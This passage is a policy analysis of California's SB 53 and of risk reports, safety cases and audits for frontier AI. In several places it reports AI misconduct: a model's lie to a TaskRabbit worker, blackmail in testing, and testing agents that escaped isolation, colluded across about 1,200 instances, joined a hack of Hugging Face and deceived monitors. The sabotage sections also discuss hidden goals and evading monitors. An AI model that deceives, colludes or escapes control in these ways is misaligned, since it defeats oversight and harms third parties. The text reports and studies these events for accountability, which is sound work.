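But training compute is not among the eleven items in the report, and OpenAI kept that figure secret for GPT-4. If a developer publishes nothing about a model, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the developer broke the law or the model was below the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and one factor it must consider is whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

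The law also lets large developers decide whether a modification to a model is substantial enough to require a new report. Each developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides this. Kevin Bankston's worry that specialised versions of Gemini might never get their own reports therefore still applies.

### Redactions, misleading statements and penalties

Developers may redact their documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

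This responds to NTIA's complaint about unexplained gaps. But it may make little difference to transparency reports, because developers only have to provide summaries. A company that doesn't want to publish the number of test runs can omit it from the summary, leaving nothing to redact.

The ban on misleading statements could have more effect. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. The ban seems to cover blog posts and statements to journalists as well, because its wording is not limited to transparency reports.

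Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The inconsistent risk ratings in Anthropic's Fable 5 card would probably be exempt.

These rules could encourage a cautious company to write less, because extra detail brings no legal benefit and the state could challenge every additional claim about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exemption reduces the company's legal risk but does not remove it.

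Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Within 30 days of making a material change, they must publish the new version with a justification. Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic redefined its CB-2 threshold for biological weapons while calling the change a clarification. SB 53 now requires a company to publicly justify a material change to any such threshold in its framework, although the company still makes the first judgement about whether the change is material.

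A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue for. One maximum penalty would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million a year, the smallest the penalty could apply to. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $15 million for the same company. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for one that never publishes its seven items.

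### How the bill became weaker

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. In 2024 the legislature passed his SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

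System cards supplied some of the evidence for the law. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, describes GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker and Claude Opus 4's blackmail, citing the system card for each. The committee also complained that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth", which can give the false impression that some models are safer than others.

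The law does little to address that complaint. Its opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the deemed-compliance clause accepts whatever format a company already uses. The committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures.

The bill had been more demanding two months earlier. The table compares the July 8 version with the enacted text. The summary of the July 8 version comes from the committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025).

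| Subject | Bill of July 8, 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Publish the results, the steps taken and how well the safeguards worked | Publish summaries of the assessments, results and other steps |
| Outside testers | Publish their results, the time and extent of their access before release, whether they were independent, and any limits on their work or on what they could disclose | Summarise the extent of their involvement |
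| Deploying a model that would pose a catastrophic risk | Publish the reasoning, how the company decided, and the limits of its assessments | Not in the report |
| Risks from internal use | Publish the assessments on a schedule the company sets | Send summaries confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Reproducibility | State in the safety protocol how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | Not required |
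| Misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Banned | Banned unless made in good faith and reasonable |
| Number of people killed or seriously injured for a risk to be catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Penalty | Amount left open | Up to $1 million per violation |

Readers of system cards lose the most from the change in the row on outside testers. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports rarely described the access and resources their testers had. The July bill would have required part of that information for every new model. METR voluntarily disclosed such details about its work on Claude Opus 5.5.

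The item on reproducibility would also have been useful. It would have required companies to say when outsiders could not repeat their tests, though not to make those tests reproducible. Researchers at Simula later had to work out from the Fable 5 card whether outsiders could repeat its tests.

A company releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk would also have had to defend the decision in public. Under the EU's code, companies give this kind of justification to the AI Office rather than the public. California requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, so readers learn the procedure but not the reasons for a particular decision.

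By contrast, halving the number of people who must be harmed for a risk to count as catastrophic brought more risks within the law. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition in other ways, for example by requiring the harm to come from a single incident instead of a wider "scheme, or course of conduct".

### What the committee had wanted to add

The best-known provision dropped from the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030. On July 16, the committee proposed adding it to the July 8 bill, along with other amendments, and Wiener agreed.

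| Committee proposal, July 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Annual outside audits from 2030 of whether companies follow their own safety protocols | Removed |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities in both the protocol and the transparency report, with test results and reasoning | Thresholds stayed in the framework; the report needs only summaries |
| A minimum of $100 million in revenue for a developer to be covered | Raised to $500 million, with a basic report for smaller frontier developers |
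| Disclosure of whether the company could fully shut down a model | Removed |
| Notice to the Attorney General when a model first crosses certain thresholds | Removed |
| Notice to the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent threat | Kept for imminent risks of death or serious injury |
| A yearly anonymised public summary of incidents | Became a yearly report to the legislature and governor from 2027 |

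The committee drew its proposal on thresholds directly from the cards. It noticed that Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini described those models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The committee reasoned that if companies published their thresholds and results, outside experts could test models against the same thresholds and check the reported results.

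### Supporters, opponents and reasons

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Labour unions, AI safety organisations, Common Sense Media, the University of California and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless lawmakers made further changes. These positions may be slightly out of date, because the committee compiled them within days of the final amendments.

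Anthropic argued that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and gave its system cards as an example. It wrote that without a law, companies building more powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. This is a good argument, and it also suited Anthropic, because a company that already writes cards of more than 100 pages gains from a rule that requires little extra work from it and binds its competitors.

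The Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that the law should depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. The governor's expert group had made a similar point, using the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. The objection overstates the role of size, since frontier developers with revenue below $500 million still have to publish the basic report and report serious incidents. But the law imposes no requirements on a small company that builds a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations.

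The same groups wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, arguing that a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error. The final law has no such period. It would have badly weakened the deadline for transparency reports. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's card for Deep Research both appeared about three weeks after release, well within 60 days.

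The committee wrote that the September changes were "to address opposition concerns". Its list includes dropping the audits, simplifying the disclosures, making the internal-use assessments confidential and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The industry groups thanked lawmakers for the switch to summaries and warned in their letter that cybercriminals and foreign adversaries might get hold of sensitive information. The act keeps reports on internal use confidential for a similar stated reason.

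That concern justifies withholding details of a vulnerability, but it is a poor reason to drop the rule on outside testers' access, since an attacker gains nothing useful from knowing that a tester had ten days of access.

The governor's office also took part in the negotiations. In the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanks Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", but does not say which parts changed.

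### Cards and complaints in 2026

The 2026 cards are weak evidence that the law changed anything. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 covers the four subjects that large developers must summarise: conclusions about dangerous capabilities, the results behind them, outside testing and safeguards. But Anthropic published similar information before the law required it.

xAI would be a better test, because it had been slow to publish anything on Grok 4 but documented Grok 4.6 extensively in 2026. This is what one would expect if the law was working, but xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, so the improvement might have happened without California.

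The first complaints concerned conduct as well as disclosure. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of not following its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Under the White House and Seoul promises, such an accusation could only embarrass a company, but a company can now be penalized for breaching its framework even if its card is complete. The Midas Project cannot bring the case itself and has to persuade the Attorney General to do so.

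Employees may be better placed than outside groups to notice a misleading card. The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. Lawmakers removed this protection for contractors in September 2025, and the committee noted that the change excluded outside red-teamers and auditors.

Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). A Carnegie Endowment report published that November treats the law as an early step. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that SB 53 should produce evidence for later policies. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their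 claims.

The law currently relies more on trust in developers than on verification. Without the audits, nobody has the routine job of checking whether the test results in a system card are right. The Carnegie report likewise concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also lists basic questions the state still has to answer, such as how detailed the safety frameworks should be.

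Independent reviewers may be hard to find. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's expert group and co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic. One of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI, and another co-author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' confidential summaries.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July hack of Hugging Face and other incidents. The Office of the Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

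CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* names two legal grounds, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both are much broader than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack. No court has tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

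The rule on transparency reports applies when a company deploys a model, so it would not have helped much here. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, and one of the two models involved had not been released.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack to the state under SB 53. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The July 2025 version of the bill also counted financial loss or property damage, which might have covered an attack on another company's servers.

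Another category in the final law could apply. It covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Bonta's complaint describes models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", so the state could argue that some of the incidents qualify. OpenAI could answer that none of them came close to harming 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage.

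Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public would not know if OpenAI had warned the state about its agents before July or had reported that everything was under control. The July 2025 bill would have required OpenAI to publish such assessments.

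Even California's Attorney General says he has had trouble getting information. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

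### Plans to strengthen the law

Two days after the lawsuit, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for mandatory standards and oversight. A panel of four experts had written them after the summer's cyberattacks. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists proposals that would:

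- require independent auditors to test models
- set state standards for safety, security and transparency
- cut the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours
- protect contractors and former employees who report dangers
- let officials order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous system

Two of these would bring back audits and the protection of contractors, which lawmakers had removed from SB 53 in 2025. Wiener had predicted in February that audits might return under the next governor. But Newsom, who was about to leave office, had already signed laws in September on auditor standards and a state registry of auditors, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports.

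On November 23, the governor said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. State lawmakers could not introduce new bills until December 7.

For system cards, the proposed transparency standards could matter more than the shutdown power, which got more press coverage. SB 53 has no rule on how much detail a summary needs. A state standard could require companies to report the number of test runs, the version tested and how much access outside testers had, all of which they can now leave out.

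### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's legislature had already passed it when California was still debating SB 53, and at that stage the two were quite different. The California committee compared them in 2025:

| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required | Required |
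| Transparency report for each deployed model | None | Required |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million for a first violation of the transparency rules, $30 million for repeats | $1 million per violation |

That version of the RAISE Act gave system cards no legal role. New York would have relied on audits and large fines, while California relied on reports that companies write themselves.

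The amended act is closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, which adopted them in 2026. The agreement used California's category of "large frontier developers" and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but kept the 72-hour deadline. Unlike California's law, it also created an office, within the state's Department of Financial Services, to oversee the developers and publish annual reports. That office could compare companies' disclosures every year, whereas California's Attorney General mainly acts when someone suspects a violation.

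Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count New York and Illinois among the states that SB 53 inspired. Illinois also requires audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on laws that require companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. That consensus is about frameworks, which a state can require without mentioning system cards, as New York did at first.

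### The federal position

The federal government opposes separate state rules for frontier AI. An executive order of December 11, 2025 discourages them in favour of a uniform national policy, and Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that AI executives met President Trump in September 2026 to endorse industry self-regulation. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could replace California's reporting duty with a weaker one or none.

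## Risk reports, safety cases and outside audits

A system card describes one model at the time of its release, so it leaves out events such as the hack of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during testing. It also gives readers little help in deciding whether to believe the developer. Companies have begun to write other documents that fill some of these gaps, and lawmakers have turned to outside audits.

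| Document or check | Question that a card leaves open | Who writes it | Who can verify it | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report | How dangerous are all the company's models together, including those it uses only internally? | The developer | Employees and invited reviewers | Anthropic's reports of February and August 2026 |
| Safety case | Why is it safe enough to take the next step? | The developer | Internal reviewers, and auditors with enough access | An internal process at OpenAI |
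| Incident report | What went wrong, and why? | The developer or outside investigators | Anyone with access to the records | Reports on the Hugging Face hack |
| Audit | Are the developer's claims true? | An outside organisation | A body that supervises auditors, where there is one | New state laws and voluntary pledges |

### Anthropic's risk reports

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Semafor reported that the company dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The new version introduced public safety goals and regular risk reports, according to Anthropic's change log for the policy (2026). Readers therefore got more information about the risks but a weaker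 promise about how Anthropic would respond to them.

Anthropic had first done a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act against human interests on their own. It came with an internal review and another by METR.

Anthropic's first full risk report is about 100 pages long, and the company expects to publish a new one every three to six months. The report covers Anthropic's safeguards as well as its models. For each danger, Anthropic estimates how much risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and how much risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. A company could do well on the first measure merely because its competitors are just as dangerous.

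| Danger | Anthropic's rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model working inside an organisation | Very low but not negligible |
| AI that automates research and development | Very low |
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with new types | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The sabotage chapter is the best illustration of how a risk report differs from a card. It concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding. Anthropic worried that such a model might, for example, falsify safety research or plant weaknesses in code. Its argument that this was very unlikely has four main claims:

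1. Models trained with Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently. People had used the similar Opus 4.5 widely without seeing warning signs, and researchers who deliberately tried to train models with hidden goals found it difficult.
2. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for such goals and found no evidence of them.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from these tests.
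4. The model is too limited in secret reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while Anthropic monitors it.

Anthropic considers none of the first three claims sufficient alone. The second depends heavily on the third, because a clean test result means little if the model can fool the testers. The evidence on this was mixed. Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention when told to do so. Anthropic called this concerning but did not think it undermined the conclusion. It also acknowledged that it could not rule out dangerous behaviour in situations it had not tested.

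Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. To check whether its training tasks might encourage a model to seek power, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 score each task from 0 to 100, and no task scored above 18. The company offered the scores to quantify its researchers' intuition. But the scores came from a model very similar to the one being examined, and the scoring program failed on a small fraction of tasks.

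Much of this evidence also appears in the Opus 4.6 system card. The risk report also explains what each result is meant to prove, so critics can dispute a particular step in the argument rather than the tone of a summary.

### What reviewers found

METR (2026) reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's report. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it was persuaded by evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests.

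Anthropic planned to revise the chapter in response. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concludes that the evidence falls short.

Outsiders cannot find mistakes such as a miscounted answer by reading a published summary. METR saw non-public material for this review, and it worked from an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report for an earlier review on sabotage (METR, 2026). In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic wrote that it would show the redacted passages to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

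Anthropic still selects its outside reviewers, although since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has had to approve the selection. The trust can also request a review itself. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August risk report, and he urged it to request one next time.

### What the August report disclosed

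The second risk report, published on August 14, 2026, contains several facts that a system card would not normally include. Over eleven months, Anthropic had processed 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were switched off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was a failure in the company's operations rather than a property of any one model.

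Anthropic also revealed an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. The company had no plans to release Model 2, so under the usual practice it would not have had a card. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models.

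Anthropic raised its rating for harm from misaligned models to "low". It now split the risk into three parts: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. In symbols, the calculation is

risk = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

where *p* is the probability of each kind of misalignment, *h* is the expected harm if it occurs, and *u* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

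Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He disagrees with Anthropic most clearly about *u* for the second kind. Anthropic thought safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm, but he argues that if nobody has detected a problem, probably nobody has fixed it. Because the terms are multiplied, if safeguards stop 20 percent of the harm instead of 80 percent, *u* rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and that part of the risk quadruples.

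He was also sceptical that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. The company had overlooked 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended internet access during evaluations, until OpenAI's incident prompted a review. He faulted the report for not including cyberattacks among its main dangers.

Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to expect little from risk reports, because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. That is an advantage over a card, but it depends on Anthropic staying candid. The report covered events only up to July 15, so it was a month out of date when it appeared.

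Google publishes Frontier Safety Framework reports, which apply that framework to its models. They resemble the risk chapters of a card more than Anthropic's company-wide assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google submits its response plan to internal bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council for approval, according to the policy text reproduced in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Outsiders can read that a model reached a threshold, but they have no part in judging whether the response is adequate.

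### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

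Anthropic's four claims about sabotage are structured much like a safety case. A developer can publish a card full of bad results and still release the model, but when a safety case is a condition for going ahead, the work stops if the case is inadequate.

OpenAI adopted this idea on September 28, 2026, when it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. One reason is that a safety case for training has to cover abilities the model does not have yet.

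According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines work like this:

1. The training team explains how it will train the model to behave well, keep it contained and monitor it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
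3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time, the training pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company activates its plan for pausing all affected runs.

The dissenting report is the most useful part, because people who want to finish a training run are unlikely to look hard for reasons to stop it. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines give the company's oversight bodies access to the safety case, and auditors enough access to check it. The public gets the findings after a serious incident, so it would learn why the company had thought a run was safe mainly after that run had gone wrong.

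By November, OpenAI had introduced a safety case process and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also cut its frontier training off from the live internet. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure whether OpenAI's September plan would be enough, but thought it would be a huge improvement if the company carried out all of it.

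### Reports after an incident

The reports on the Hugging Face hack show what outside authors can add after an incident. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published accounts on August 26, 2026. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

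No card could have included these findings. METR could reach a conclusion about the agents' motives only because it had records of their reasoning and messages. Such an investigation comes too late to prevent the harm it describes, but it can show which claims in earlier documents were wrong. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain its most capable models.

### What an auditor would need to see

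*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone cannot produce justified trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes that outside auditors use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would also compare each developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards.

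An auditor would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. To do this, the auditor might need access to:

- the model's internals and the training process
- records of how the company allocates its computing power
- records of how it makes safety decisions
- interviews with staff

The third and fourth items would let an auditor check whether the company followed the process its card describes. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits must cover the whole company because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

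One proposed framework for auditing AI companies defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors have more access, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. METR's brief evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 shows how far current practice is from those levels.

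Under the proposal, an auditor would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse if they stopped being true. Automatic checks would look for changes between full audits. With annual audits alone, a gap in safeguards as long as the eleven-month one Anthropic disclosed could open just after one audit and close before the next, although an auditor who examined the year's records might still find it.

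### Laws and pledges so far

| Measure | What it provides | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Yes |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (September 2026) | Standards for auditors and a state registry of them | Yes |
| White House accord (September 29, 2026) | An external auditor, internal controls and a board committee | No |
| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI (September 2026) | Outside evaluators embedded in the company | No |

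Illinois has gone furthest, by requiring the regular audits that California removed from SB 53. California has started with a registry of auditors. This makes sense if the main problem is a lack of qualified people, but a registry does little for transparency until companies have to hire from it. As of November, a requirement for independent auditors to test frontier models had been recommended but not adopted.

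The White House accord covers more companies than the pledges on embedded evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It has no legal force, so a company that hired a lenient auditor, or none, would face only criticism, as with the 2023 company promises.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, could see a model during training, months before it has a card, and could notice problems that an annual auditor would have to reconstruct. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment. But evaluators who work alongside the staff every day may become reluctant to criticise them. How much the evaluators can tell the public will depend on their contracts. Brundage and colleagues found that developers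 usually grant access under individually negotiated terms that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence what gets published.

Lawmakers could also require more disclosure about internal use without waiting for auditors. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models.

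### Objections to audits

Too few people can audit AI companies. Auditors need to understand AI evaluation, computer security and corporate governance, and the companies they would audit want to hire the same people. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the shortage and suggest accrediting auditors, letting several organisations share an audit, and starting most developers at the first level of assurance. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. These would protect independence but worsen the shortage at first.

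Payment is harder to fix. An auditor has a reason to please a developer that chooses and pays it. METR avoided this for Opus 5.5 by working without pay, but unpaid work seems unlikely to support annual audits of every frontier developer. The paper's remedies include disclosing financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the client.

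Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors" like the US body that oversees the accountants of public companies. It could withdraw accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. If that body set the rules for audits, the audited companies would have a large say in what counts as passing. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a larger market for audits.

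The most important objection for system cards is that confidential audits could replace public information. A company might say only that it had passed and stop publishing the test results that outsiders now examine. Brundage and colleagues would allow auditors to publish a summary or a redacted report while the full version goes to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators. Such a summary could omit the same details that developers leave out of their cards, such as the number of runs behind a percentage.

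The paper does offer some protection by proposing that every audit report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning in a standard structure. Lawmakers could go further by requiring an audit in addition to the card and having the auditor check the numbers the company has already published. METR's review of the February risk report comes close to this. METR used confidential material but published its disagreement with Anthropic's reasoning, and anyone can compare the two documents.
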